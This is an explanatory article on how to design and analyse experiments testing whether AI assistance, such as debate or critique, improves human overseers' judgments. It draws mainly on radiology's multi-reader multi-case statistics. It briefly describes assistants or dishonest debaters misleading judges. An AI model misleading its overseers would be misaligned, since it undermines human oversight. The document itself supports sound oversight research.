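# Measuring whether AI assistance improves human overseers' judgments

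## Judges, cases and the question an oversight experiment asks

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People compare a model's outputs and mark the better ones, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those. This depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that this may become difficult to do efficiently once AI systems match or exceed human ability on a wide range of tasks. The problem can also arise before then. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts as scalable oversight any task where expertise, cost or time limits what human evaluators can do.

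Many proposed remedies give the human overseer an AI assistant. The assistant can mislead as well as inform, so experiments are needed to tell whether it improves the overseer's judgment. Researchers have asked people hard questions, with and without help, and counted the right answers.

The best-known form of help is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

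In critique, a simpler arrangement, an AI system lists the flaws it finds in a piece of work, and a person judges the work using those comments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is one of several recent papers to build on this idea. It cites an earlier finding that explains the interest in critique: larger models produce outputs that are harder to critique, but they also become better critics.

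Assisted review covers the remaining cases, where a person does an ordinary checking job with an AI tool. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave such a tool to people checking AI-written factual claims. It improved their accuracy, but they over-relied on it when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. In this field, over-reliance means doing worse with assistance than without it on the cases where the AI is wrong.

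Results differ across these experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the record on debate as mixed: early experiments with short debates found no gain in accuracy, while later ones found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Some of this disagreement must reflect real differences between protocols. Some may come from which people took part and which questions they got, and an experiment can separate the two sources only if its design and analysis account for variation in both people and questions. UK AISI lists the experimental design of such human studies as an open problem. Radiologists have worked on a closely related problem since the 1990s, because they need to know whether a new tool helps a varied group of experts read a varied set of scans.

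### The parts of an experiment

A judge is a person whose judgments the experimenter measures, called a "reader" in radiology. A case is one item to judge, such as a question, a claim, a program or a scan. The condition is the form of help the judge gets, which may be none. A reading is one judge's judgment of one case under one condition. The assistance effect is the average difference in judgment quality between an assisted condition and a comparison condition.

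In a crossed design, every judge judges every case. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, describe a typical example from radiology. Ten radiologists looked for colon polyps in scans of the same 107 patients. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with computer assistance and once without, for a total of 2,140 readings. The two readings were two months apart so that memory of the first would fade. Radiologists call such a study a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study when its analysis extends the results to new judges and new cases. In a nested design, each judge has a separate set of cases, or each condition has its own judges or its own cases.

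That last step depends on whether the experimenter treats the judges and cases as random or fixed factors. Judges are a random factor if the experimenter regards them as a sample and wants a conclusion about the larger population, and a fixed factor if only these judges matter. The same distinction applies to cases. Treating a factor as fixed is legitimate and makes results look more precise, but the results then support a narrower claim.

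The simplest definition of judgment quality is accuracy, the share of readings that are correct. When cases are either positive (the scan shows a polyp, the program contains a bug) or negative, accuracy does not show which kind the judge gets wrong. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the judge calls positive, and specificity, the share of negative cases that the judge calls negative, measure the two separately. A judge who becomes more suspicious gains sensitivity and usually loses specificity, without necessarily getting better at telling positive cases from negative ones.

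The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. The judge rates each case, say from 0 to 100, instead of answering yes or no. The analyst picks a threshold, counts every rating above it as a "yes", computes sensitivity and specificity, and repeats this for every other threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity. The area under it (AUC) equals the chance that the judge rates a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

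The choice between these measures can reverse a finding. In the polyp study, computer assistance raised one radiologist's sensitivity by 21 percentage points and lowered specificity by 15, and that radiologist's AUC fell. Another gained no sensitivity and only 4 points of specificity, but had one of the largest rises in AUC. Mallett and colleagues attribute this to the ratings, which the radiologists mostly gave only when they thought they saw a polyp. They conclude that sensitivity and specificity were the more reliable measures for this task. In debate experiments, a question with two candidate answers often has no natural "positive" side, so accuracy is the obvious measure.

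### Which judges, which cases, which AI, compared with what

An experiment can estimate the average effect of AI assistance on human judgment if it specifies the population of judges, the population of cases, the AI system and the alternative used for comparison. Changing any of these can change the answer, so "Does AI assistance improve human judgment?" is too loose a question for an experiment to answer.

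Judges differ in what they already know. An assistant that supplies basic facts will help someone new to a subject a lot but a specialist only a little, so an effect measured on paid online volunteers may not hold for professional auditors.

The mix of cases matters at least as much, especially the share on which the AI is wrong. Suppose that AI help raises accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 20 when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right on 75% of cases, accuracy rises by 2.5 points on average. If it is right on half of them, accuracy falls by 5 points, even with the same assistant and judges. Actual experiments differ by this much. A consultant argues for the right answer half the time by design, whereas Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people on questions where the model was right 75% of the time and told them that it was usually,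 but not always, correct.

An experiment that uses a single AI model in effect treats the model as a fixed factor. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, shows why this matters. It computes the reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, of ratings from a panel of three models. Reliability is 0.93 if the three are treated as a sample of possible models and 0.98 if they are treated as the only models of interest. The tutorial accepts the higher figure only for claims about this particular panel's judgments. An oversight experiment with one assistant doesn't provide the data to calculate the first kind of figure, so its result supports claims only about that assistant. Because models change so quickly, this seriously limits what any one experiment can tell us.

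Differences in the comparison condition are the biggest obstacle to comparing studies. Judges who read a debate might be compared with unaided judges, with judges who have a consultant, or with their own answers from before the debate. Recchia and colleagues argue that experimenters should check whether an oversight protocol beats simply accepting the model's answer. This is a stricter test, because a protocol can make people much more accurate and still leave them no more accurate than the model.

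### Why readings are not independent

If 20 judges each read the same 30 debates, their 600 answers are clustered by debate and by judge, so they are not 600 separate pieces of evidence. For example, if the dishonest side in one debate finds an excellent misleading quotation, perhaps 15 of the 20 judges will fall for it. Those 15 wrong answers all come from one debate, and a new set of debates might not include anything like it. Similarly, a judge who skims will make related mistakes on many cases.

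Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the point with a cat food experiment. A manufacturer compares two recipes over 28 days and records 56 meals. Cats eat an average of 92.9 grams of one recipe and 107.2 grams of the other, and a standard test gives p = 0.09, mild evidence for the second recipe. But only seven cats took part, and 56 meals from seven cats provide less evidence about cats in general than 56 meals from 56 cats would. Because each cat ate both recipes, the analyst can adjust for some cats eating more than others. The analyst can't remove the effect of individual cats preferring one recipe, and has only seven cats from which to estimate how much those preferences vary.

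Most experimenters remember that their participants are a sample but forget that their materials are too. Herbert Clark, building on work by Coleman in 1964, raised this problem in the psychology of language in "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" (1973). A typical experiment of the time compared how people responded to two types of word. The researcher averaged each person's responses over the words, tested the difference across people, and drew a conclusion about the two types. Clark objected that the words were also a sample, with quirks of their own, and that this test supported a conclusion only about the particular words on the list. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, add that language researchers can hardly avoid sampling, since no experiment could include every possible sentence. The same is true of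 the questions people might ask an AI system.

Clark proposed running the test twice, once across people (giving a statistic called F1) and once across words (F2), then combining the results into a single stricter statistic, min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2). Many researchers adopted a laxer standard, running both tests and declaring success if both came out significant. But each test ignores one source of variation, so passing both does not guarantee that a result would pass a test that accounts for both sources together. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found by simulation that either test alone could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also found that min F′ is very conservative under some conditions.

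Better software eventually made a direct solution practical. A mixed-effects model estimates, in one analysis, the average effect of the condition (the fixed part) and the variation among people and among items (the random parts). Baayen and colleagues set this out for language research. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, then applied the argument to social psychology, where people respond to photographs of faces and researchers seldom treated the photographs as a sample. They showed that ignoring either random factor biases the analysis substantially, and demonstrated the alternative by reanalysing several well-known data sets. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) extended the approach to a full range of crossed and nested designs, and suggested that many failed replications in psychology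 stem from ignoring a random factor.

Replace "faces" with "debates" and the argument applies to oversight experiments without further change.

### The variance of an assistance effect

How much precision does the sharing of judges and cases cost? Take the fully crossed design, in which J judges each judge K cases in both conditions. One can write each reading as a sum of parts:

reading = condition average + judge + case + judge-by-case + judge-by-condition + case-by-condition + residual

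The "judge" part reflects how good this judge is in general, and the "case" part reflects how easy this case is. The judge-by-case part allows for a judge who happens to know about this topic. These three parts don't depend on the condition, but the next two do. The judge-by-condition part reflects that some judges do better than others with a given form of help, and the case-by-condition part reflects that a form of help can make some cases unusually easy or hard. The residual is everything else, including luck.

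Now subtract a judge's unassisted reading of a case from the same judge's assisted reading of it. The judge, case and judge-by-case parts appear in both readings with the same value, so they cancel. A weak judge is weak in both conditions and a hard question is hard in both. This is the great advantage of the crossed design, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparing conditions item by item for the same reason. What survives the subtraction is the true effect plus two judge-by-condition terms, two case-by-condition terms and two residuals. Averaging over all judges and cases then gives

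variance of the assistance effect = 2 × [ judge-by-condition variance / J + case-by-condition variance / K + residual variance / (J × K) ]

The 2 appears because each of the two conditions contributes its own draw of every term. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Judd and colleagues write an equivalent formula with the conditions coded +1 and −1, so their judge and case "slope" variances are half the size of the interaction variances here.

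Only the residual term shrinks with the total number of readings. The judge-by-condition term shrinks only with the number of judges, and the case-by-condition term shrinks only with the number of cases, however many judges are added.

The simplest mixed-effects model includes only "random intercepts" for judges and cases, which allow some judges to be better and some cases to be easier. Those differences cancel when the conditions are compared. The standard error depends on how much the effect of the condition varies from judge to judge and from case to case, and the model needs "random slopes" to capture that variation. Barr and colleagues found that models with intercepts only can have "catastrophically high" rates of false positives when such variation exists. So readers cannot tell whether an analysis was sound just from a statement that it "included random effects for participants and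 items".

The cancellation also depends on the design. If each judge works in only one condition, the assisted group may happen to contain better judges, and the judge variance comes back into the formula. If each judge sees a case only once, in one condition or the other, the judge-by-case variance comes back. Many oversight experiments have to accept one of these sources of variance, because a judge who has read a debate about a case can no longer judge that case as if they hadn't. When readings are scored only as right or wrong, the formula is an approximation, but it works well enough unless accuracy is close to 0 or 100%. Radiology's two standard analyses, the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz (DBM) and Obuchowski-Rockette (OR) methods, also handle measures such as the AUC.

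### An invented example: 20 judges and 30 cases

In a made-up but plausible example, twenty judges each judge 30 cases with and without an AI assistant, and their accuracy is near 75%. The judge-by-condition variance is 0.0025, the case-by-condition variance is 0.02 and the residual variance is 0.12. This means the true benefit of the assistant has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between judges and about 20 between cases. The benefit varies more between cases because the assistant helps judges on some questions and misleads them on others.

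The formula gives 2 × [0.0025/20 + 0.02/30 + 0.12/600] = 0.00198. The square root is 0.045, so the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points. About two thirds of the variance comes from the case-by-condition term.

An analyst who treats the 600 readings in each condition as independent would get a standard error of 2.5 points. A right-or-wrong outcome with 75% accuracy has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the square root of 2 × 0.1875/600 is 0.025.

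Suppose the assistant raises accuracy by 6 points. Dividing that gain by its standard error gives z, and researchers conventionally call the result significant when z exceeds 1.96.

| How the analyst treats the data | Standard error (points) | z for a 6-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| All readings independent | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| Judges random, cases fixed | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cases random, judges fixed | 4.16 | 1.44 |
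| Judges and cases both random | 4.45 | 1.35 |

The first analyst reports a clear success. The last analyst reports a 95% interval from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15, which is consistent with the assistant being either useless or excellent. If the assistant had no average effect, the first analyst would still report a significant difference about 27% of the time, rather than the nominal 5%.

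The analysis in the second row computes a score for each judge in each condition and runs a paired test on the 20 differences, because readings from one judge are related. With these numbers the precaution changes almost nothing, since the variation that matters is between cases. The analysis is correct for a claim about new judges on these 30 cases, but wrong for the claim that most readers will take away. Clark's min F′ is a little stricter than the correct test, corresponding to a z of about 1.23 here rather than 1.35.

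An experimenter with a larger budget would gain more precision by adding cases than by adding judges. Doubling the judges from 20 to 40 lowers the standard error from 4.5 points to 4.1, while doubling the cases from 30 to 60 lowers it to 3.3 with the same number of additional readings. Even an unlimited number of judges would leave the error at 3.7 points if they all judged the same 30 cases, which is still higher than the error with 20 judges and 60 cases.

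Judd and colleagues report that this limit surprises many researchers, who assume that enough participants will give any study adequate power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists). They cite a review of research on detecting lies in which the average study had 80 participants assessing only 12 people. The number of judges would matter more than the number of cases if judges differed greatly in how they used the assistant while its benefit was steady across cases. Researchers can tell which situation they are in only by estimating the two variances, which takes a study with a reasonable number of both judges and cases.

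## How radiology compares two ways of reading scans

Radiologists have been estimating these variances since the early 1990s, mostly with the DBM method, which Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published in 1992, and the OR method, which Obuchowski and Rockette published in 1995. DBM breaks each judge's score down into a contribution from every case. OR keeps one score per judge and condition, and estimates how much those scores vary together because the judges read the same cases. Researchers still use both methods, including to study AI assistance. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, for example, applies DBM to cardiologists' readings with and without AI.

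Statisticians in this field often use one data set to explain their methods. In 1993 Carolyn Van Dyke and colleagues compared two kinds of MRI for detecting thoracic aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. Spin-echo MRI gives still images, and cine MRI shows a moving sequence. The patients were 45 people with a dissection and 69 without. Five radiologists read both kinds of scan for all 114 patients, making 1,140 readings, and rated each scan from 1 (definitely no dissection) to 5 (definitely a dissection).

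The online textbook chapter *Chapter 21 Obuchowski Rockette Applications* lists the AUC of every judge in both conditions. The differences below come from the unrounded values.

| Judge | Cine AUC | Spin-echo AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.859 | 0.905 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.930 | 0.100 |
| Average | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.044 |

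All five radiologists did better with spin-echo, but the evidence that other radiologists reading other patients would also do better narrowly misses the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) gives p = 0.0517 and a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.00036 to 0.088.

### DBM: a score for every case

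An analyst who wants to separate the variation between judges from the variation between cases needs a score for each judge on each case. The AUC doesn't provide one, because it describes how a judge ranks a whole set of cases. DBM gets around this with the jackknife, a general statistical technique of leaving out one observation at a time. *Chapter 17 Significance Testing using the DBM Method* describes it as a way of teasing out how the result depends on each case. The steps are:

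1. Compute one judge's AUC in one condition from all K cases.
2. Leave out one case and compute the AUC again.
3. Calculate that case's pseudovalue: K × (full AUC) − (K − 1) × (reduced AUC).
4. Repeat for every case, judge and condition.
5. Run an analysis of variance on the pseudovalues, with judges and cases as random factors.

For example, judge 1 had a cine AUC of 0.9196. Suppose this judge rated one patient with a dissection above only half of the patients without one. Leaving out this poor reading raises the AUC to 0.92914, so the patient's pseudovalue is 114 × 0.9196 − 113 × 0.92914, or about −0.16. A patient with a dissection whom the judge rated above every patient without one would have a pseudovalue of about 1.13. Pseudovalues can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so they are not AUCs for single patients, but better readings get higher values. When the analyst computes the AUC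 directly from the ratings, a judge's pseudovalues average to exactly that judge's AUC.

The calculation becomes much simpler when the score is plain accuracy. Suppose a judge gets S of K cases right, and let x be 1 if the judge got a particular case right and 0 if not. Accuracy on all the cases is S/K, and accuracy without this case is (S − x)/(K − 1). The pseudovalue is therefore

K × S/K − (K − 1) × (S − x)/(K − 1) = S − (S − x) = x

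When each judgment is either right or wrong, the pseudovalue is the 1 or 0 that the judge scored on that case, so an experimenter can skip the jackknife and run DBM's analysis of variance on the original scores.

That analysis divides the variation in the scores among the same sources as before: condition, judge, case, the interactions between them, and a residual. Each source gets a mean square (MS), a measure of how much variation goes with it. The test statistic is

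F = MS(condition) / [MS(judge-by-condition) + MS(case-by-condition) − MS(residual)]

The denominator estimates how large MS(condition) would be, on average, if the two conditions were equally good. Even then, some judges would do a little better in one condition than the other, and some cases would be a little easier, so some difference would appear by chance. Both interaction mean squares include the residual variation, so the formula subtracts it once to avoid counting it twice.

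Statisticians have criticised DBM for treating the pseudovalues as independent observations, even though the analyst computes each one from nearly the same data. *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* quotes Stephen Hillis, a University of Iowa statistician who has done much of the later work on both methods, as saying that DBM "works" but lacks firm statistical foundations. The chapter itself adds the restriction that DBM works as long as the measure is an AUC computed directly from the ratings. Neither point is a concern for plain accuracy, where the pseudovalues are the data.

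### OR: one score per judge, with correlated errors

OR starts from the ten AUCs in the table and models each of them as

AUC = overall average + condition + judge + judge-by-condition + error

The error is the gap between a judge's AUC on these 114 patients and the AUC the same judge would get on an unlimited supply of similar patients. It also includes the judge's inconsistency, since a radiologist may rate the same scan differently next month.

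An ordinary analysis of variance assumes that errors are independent. Here they can't be, because all ten AUCs come from the same patients. OR therefore allows for three covariances, which measure how far two errors tend to go up and down together:

- Cov1 applies to the same judge in different conditions.
- Cov2 applies to different judges in the same condition.
- Cov3 applies to different judges in different conditions.

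Suppose the 45 dissections happen to be unusually obvious. All ten AUCs come out too high, which contributes to all three covariances but does not distort the comparison, because both averages rise. Now suppose the dissections happen to show up well on spin-echo and badly on cine. All five spin-echo AUCs rise and the cine AUCs do not. The judges' errors are then more alike within a condition than between conditions, so Cov2 is larger than Cov3. Cov2 − Cov3 measures the error that arises when the cases selected happen to favour one condition over the other. As before, adding judges does not reduce it.

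An analyst can estimate the covariances in several ways. The jackknife leaves out each case in turn, recomputes all ten AUCs, and measures how they vary together. The bootstrap does the same with many new sets of 114 cases, drawn from the original set with repeats allowed. DeLong's method uses a formula instead of resampling. It calculates the share of negative cases that each positive case outranks, and the share of positive cases that outrank each negative case, then measures how these shares vary together across judges and conditions. It works only for AUCs computed directly from the ratings, while the jackknife works for any measure. With each method, the analyst averages the estimates over all pairs of the same type.

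For the Van Dyke data the jackknife gives an error variance of 0.000802, with Cov1 = 0.000347, Cov2 = 0.000344 and Cov3 = 0.000239. The test statistic, with J judges, is

F = MS(condition) / [MS(judge-by-condition) + J × (Cov2 − Cov3)]

If the estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 is negative, the analyst replaces it with zero. With two conditions, the mean squares are easy to get from the table. MS(condition) is J/2 times the squared difference between the averages, or 2.5 × 0.0438² = 0.004796. MS(judge-by-condition) is half the variance of the five differences in the last column, or 0.000551. So

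F = 0.004796 / (0.000551 + 5 × 0.000105) = 0.004796 / 0.001076 = 4.46

Without the correction for shared cases F would be 8.70, almost twice as large.

To turn F into a p-value, the analyst needs the denominator's degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how precisely the data determine it. MS(judge-by-condition) comes from only five differences and has J − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom. Obuchowski and Rockette originally used this figure for the whole denominator. That is too pessimistic, because the other half of the denominator comes from 114 cases and is much steadier. Hillis derived a replacement, which for two conditions is

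degrees of freedom = (J − 1) × [denominator / MS(judge-by-condition)]²

Here it gives 4 × (0.001076/0.000551)², or about 15.3, degrees of freedom and p = 0.0517. With 4 degrees of freedom, the same F would give p = 0.10.

The standard error of the difference is √(2/5 × 0.001076) = 0.0207. Using the same estimates in the general formula for the variance of an assistance effect, about 49% of the variance comes from cases that favour one kind of MRI, 19% from radiologists who gain more or less from spin-echo, and 33% from the residual. A study with the same 114 patients and a hundred radiologists would still have a standard error of about 0.015.

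This large share for cases may not be typical. Cov2 − Cov3 is 13% of the error variance in the Van Dyke data, but it ranged from about −2% to 1% in the 20 other studies that Hillis and Schartz use for comparison. But those 20 studies all draw on the same 529 cases and two panels of six judges, so they are weak evidence about radiology in general. Hillis and Schartz expect this difference to be near zero when the two conditions are very similar.

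### How the two methods came to agree

DBM and OR give identical results in a fully crossed study if both use the same kind of AUC and OR uses the jackknife for its covariances. Quantities in one method then translate directly into quantities in the other. For example, Cov2 − Cov3 in OR equals DBM's case-by-condition variance divided by the number of cases.

This agreement holds for the modern versions, which Hillis and colleagues did much to develop. Besides introducing the new degrees of freedom, they changed how DBM handles small variances. The original procedure dropped an interaction from the model if it appeared negligible in the data, which could discard a real source of uncertainty because of one noisy estimate. The later procedure relies much less on such simplification. Hillis also relaxed OR's assumptions about the order of the three covariances and extended the method to four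 designs that are not fully crossed, including split-plot designs in which separate groups of judges read separate groups of cases.

The University of Iowa laboratory that distributes software for both methods recommends OR because its quantities are easier to interpret. Hillis and Schartz give the example of an earlier paper that used pseudovalues to estimate how much the difference between two conditions varied from judge to judge. In 14 of 20 studies, the estimate exceeded 0.125, which is impossible if every judge's true AUC lies between 0.5 and 1. Hillis and Schartz suspect that the researchers forgot to divide by the number of cases, 529. Dividing by it brings the estimates down to between 0.00013 and 0.00087, a normal range. An error this large would be easy to notice on the AUC scale, but few people know roughly how large a pseudovalue variance should be.

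### Three scopes of inference

The p-value of 0.0517 treats both judges and cases as random. The same readings also support two narrower analyses.

If the analyst treats the judges as fixed, the conclusion applies to these five radiologists reading new patients' scans, and the standard error omits the judge-by-condition variance. If the analyst treats the cases as fixed, the conclusion applies to new radiologists reading these same 114 patients' scans. The test then needs no correction for shared cases and becomes an ordinary paired t-test on the five differences.

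| Scope | Standard error | p | 95% interval | Cases needed with five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges and cases random | 0.0207 | 0.052 | −0.0004 to 0.088 | 213 |
| Judges fixed, cases random | 0.0187 | 0.019 | 0.007 to 0.080 | 126 |
| Judges random, cases fixed | 0.0149 | 0.042 | 0.003 to 0.085 | 166 |

Both narrower analyses are significant and the broad one is not, so a researcher who chose the scope after seeing the results could report either outcome without miscalculating.

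Much of the contrast comes from judge 5, a radiologist whose AUC rose by 0.100, more than twice as much as any other judge's. It was also the only AUC to change significantly when each judge was tested alone (p = 0.023). When judges are treated as fixed, judge 5's gain raises the average, and *Chapter 21 Obuchowski Rockette Applications* attributes the significant result to this one large difference. When judges are treated as random, the gain is also evidence that radiologists vary in how much they benefit from spin-echo, which makes the conclusion less certain.

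Treating the cases as fixed gives the smallest standard error, but the confidence interval is nearly as wide as in the analysis that treats both readers and cases as random. With only five differences, and so 4 degrees of freedom, the analyst multiplies the standard error by 2.78 to get half the interval's width, compared with 2.13 when both are random.

Hillis and Schartz see legitimate uses for all three. They recommend at least four judges, and preferably more, for any claim about judges in general. With fewer, they would treat the judges as fixed and present the study as a first step. Treating the cases as fixed can make sense for a secondary question, such as whether residents read as well as experienced radiologists. They ask researchers to state which population a conclusion covers and why, and complain that papers too often omit this.

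The last column of the table comes from their planning calculation, which estimates how large a new study would need to be to have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC difference of 0.05, if its variances resembled those in the Van Dyke data. The method keeps the judge-by-condition variance fixed and assumes that the error variance and covariances are inversely proportional to the number of cases. If judges and cases are both treated as random, the study needs 213 cases with five judges, 170 with six, 148 with seven or 134 with eight. Each of these plans takes between 2,040 and 2,144 readings, so the choice depends mainly on whether judges or cases are harder to find.

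With three judges, the program finds that even 2,000 cases, its limit, are not enough, and by the same formula no larger number would be. Power levels off at a little over 60% as cases are added, because three judges are too few to show how much the benefit varies between judges.

The study size needed also depends on the scope of the claim. The plan with seven judges and 148 cases has 80% power when both factors are random, 90% if the judges are fixed, and 94.5% if the cases are fixed. Researchers who plan for a narrow claim and then make the broad one will have too small a study.

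### Incomplete designs and checks by simulation

Real studies have missing readings, because a judge may drop out halfway or there may be too many cases for anyone to read them all. DBM works only for the fully crossed design, while OR also covers the other four. Brandon Gallas of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed a more flexible method, called the one-shot estimator.

This method relies on the fact that an AUC computed directly from ratings is an average of many comparisons, each between one judge's ratings of a positive case and a negative case. Two comparisons are related only if they share a judge or a case. The method estimates how strongly comparisons vary together for each pattern of sharing, such as the same judge and the same positive case, and combines these estimates into the variance of the average. It does this in a single calculation, without resampling. If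 a judge didn't read some cases, the averages leave out that judge's comparisons involving those cases. Gallas's free *iMRMC* software accepts arbitrary study designs and missing readings.

Gallas (2022), in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, splits the variance of an AUC difference into seven parts. Three depend on the cases alone, one on the judges alone, and three on both. Positive and negative cases have separate terms, so a planner can work out the effect of having, say, half as many positive cases. The standard OR calculation assumes that the new study keeps the old ratio of positive to negative cases. But Gallas's method only works for measures that are averages, such as plain accuracy, and not for an AUC from a smooth fitted curve.

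Statisticians use simulated data to check that these methods produce false positives at the advertised 5% rate, because nobody knows the true difference between the conditions in real data. They usually use a model from Roe and Metz (1997), which builds each rating by adding up random contributions from the judge, the case, their interactions with each other and with the condition, and an error, plus a fixed amount if the case is positive. If the fixed amount is the same in both conditions, the average true AUCs are equal and every significant result is a false positive. The statistician generates thousands of such data sets, analyses each one and counts the significant results. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating* matches the model to OR estimates from a real study, so that the simulated data resemble the study's data.

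Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, ran these checks with 3, 5 and 10 judges and with 50 and 100 cases, half of them positive. The false-positive rate of the OR method averaged 5.0% and ranged from 4.1% to 6.4%. The highest rates occurred with three judges.

The paper also tests a harder situation, in which the two conditions are identical in every respect, not just in average AUC. Cov2 and Cov3 are then equal, so the estimate of their difference is negative about half the time. OR replaces negative values with zero. Without that rule, the estimated variance of the AUC difference was negative in 0.3% to 10.4% of the data sets. A variance cannot be negative, so the test cannot be run on those data sets. This happened most often with three judges and 50 cases. Gallas's method has the same weakness, because its test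 statistic equals that of OR without the rule. OR is the safer choice for a small, fully crossed comparison of two very similar conditions. Gallas's method is more useful for studies with irregular gaps in the data and a reasonable number of judges.

These simulations are reassuring about the arithmetic, but they assume that ratings follow smooth bell-shaped distributions. Some radiologists' ratings look nothing like that.

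### Trouble with ratings and the AUC

Even for the Van Dyke data, the result depends on how one measures performance. Smith and Hillis (2025), in *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, reanalyse the same readings, treating both judges and cases as random. When they fit a smooth curve to each judge's ratings instead of computing the AUC directly, the difference in AUC is 0.041 (p = 0.13). When they count ratings of 3 or more as "yes" and compare sensitivity, spin-echo detects 92% of dissections and cine 82% (p = 0.02). Sensitivity is a narrower measure, but the two AUC analyses are supposed to measure the same thing. Part of the problem is judge 4, whose spin-echo ratings separated the patients so well that the program had too few points to fit a curve and returned an AUC of exactly 1 with a warning.

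Mallett and colleagues found much worse problems in the polyp study, where the radiologists mostly rated only features they thought were polyps. They were supposed to give low ratings to features that were probably not polyps, but a normal colon has too many of these to rate. The researchers had to enter a zero for every patient without a rating. The ratings then had a large spike at zero and a separate cluster of high values. Mallett and colleagues compare this to rainfall records, in which many days are dry and the amount of rain on wet days varies. Meteorologists often model such records in two separate parts.

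Patients with a rating of zero don't affect the shape of the ROC curve, so only 15% to 47% of the 107 patients affected it, depending on the radiologist. False alarms were also rare, with a median of two patients per radiologist in the unassisted readings. The observed points therefore covered a small part of the graph, and the software had to extrapolate the rest of the curve. For one radiologist, three standard calculations gave unassisted AUCs of 0.74, 0.92 and 0.95. That spread of 0.21 is about three times the typical difference between conditions in published studies, which is around 0.07.

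In another case, a radiologist had an AUC of 0.84 and two false alarms, rated 40 and 50. When Mallett and colleagues changed both ratings to 70, the AUC rose to 0.96. It should have fallen, because greater confidence in a false alarm is worse performance.

It is also unclear what the ratings mean. Mallett and colleagues cite a researcher who collected ten interpretations of "high confidence" from radiologists, including that the image was good, the finding was familiar, and they trusted their judgement. One proposed remedy is to train judges to spread their ratings over the whole scale. Mallett and colleagues object that this makes the experiment less like the work it is supposed to represent.

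Defenders of the AUC include the FDA, which preferred it for licensing at the time. They would attribute the extra polyps and extra false alarms to only a shift in the radiologists' threshold. Mallett and colleagues reply that a microscope also changes the threshold at which people detect abnormal cells, and nobody dismisses that change as irrelevant. The AUC is useful for measuring whether judges have become better at telling cases apart. But radiologists' actual decisions affect patients, so a study also needs sensitivity and specificity, and a judgment about how many false alarms one extra detection is worth.

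The polyp study can't show how common these problems are, because it is a single study and Mallett and colleagues chose five of its ten radiologists to illustrate the difficulties. The problems should be most severe when judges search for something that is either clearly there or not, and milder when every case contains a visible abnormality and they have to say how suspicious it looks.

DBM and OR work just as well for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, so none of this is a reason to avoid multi-reader multi-case analysis itself. Researchers don't always use it for all of these measures, though. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, a study of AI help in reading stroke scans, lists the combined OR and DBM analysis for AUC, sensitivity and specificity, but a Mann-Whitney test for the percentage of correct readings. That test assumes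 independent observations, and readings of the same cases aren't independent. The combined analysis would have worked for the percentage of correct readings too.

### What published studies leave out

Readers of a paper can check for such problems only if it reports enough detail. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 51 medical imaging studies published between about 2010 and 2013. It drew them from papers that cited the main works on methodology, so the sample probably makes the field look better than it is.

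Most of the studies were well designed. Of the 51, 47 were fully crossed, although 23 of those did not say so. The panels were small, with a median of six judges and fewer than ten in 69% of the studies. Two thirds of the studies selected cases by some criterion beyond the disease itself, and 11 deliberately picked difficult ones. Picking difficult cases can make an experiment more sensitive, but the results then apply to those cases and not to a radiologist's normal workload.

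The reporting was much weaker. Only six studies (12%) reported training the judges to use the rating scale. Three (6%) described how the ratings were distributed, and none of the three distributions had the bell shape that standard curve fitting assumes. Twenty-one (41%) showed no ROC curve, and only four showed the data points behind the curve. Two of those four curves extended unreasonably far beyond the data, by the reviewers' definition. A quarter of the studies gave no results for individual judges, so readers could not check whether a single person like judge 5 was responsible for the finding.

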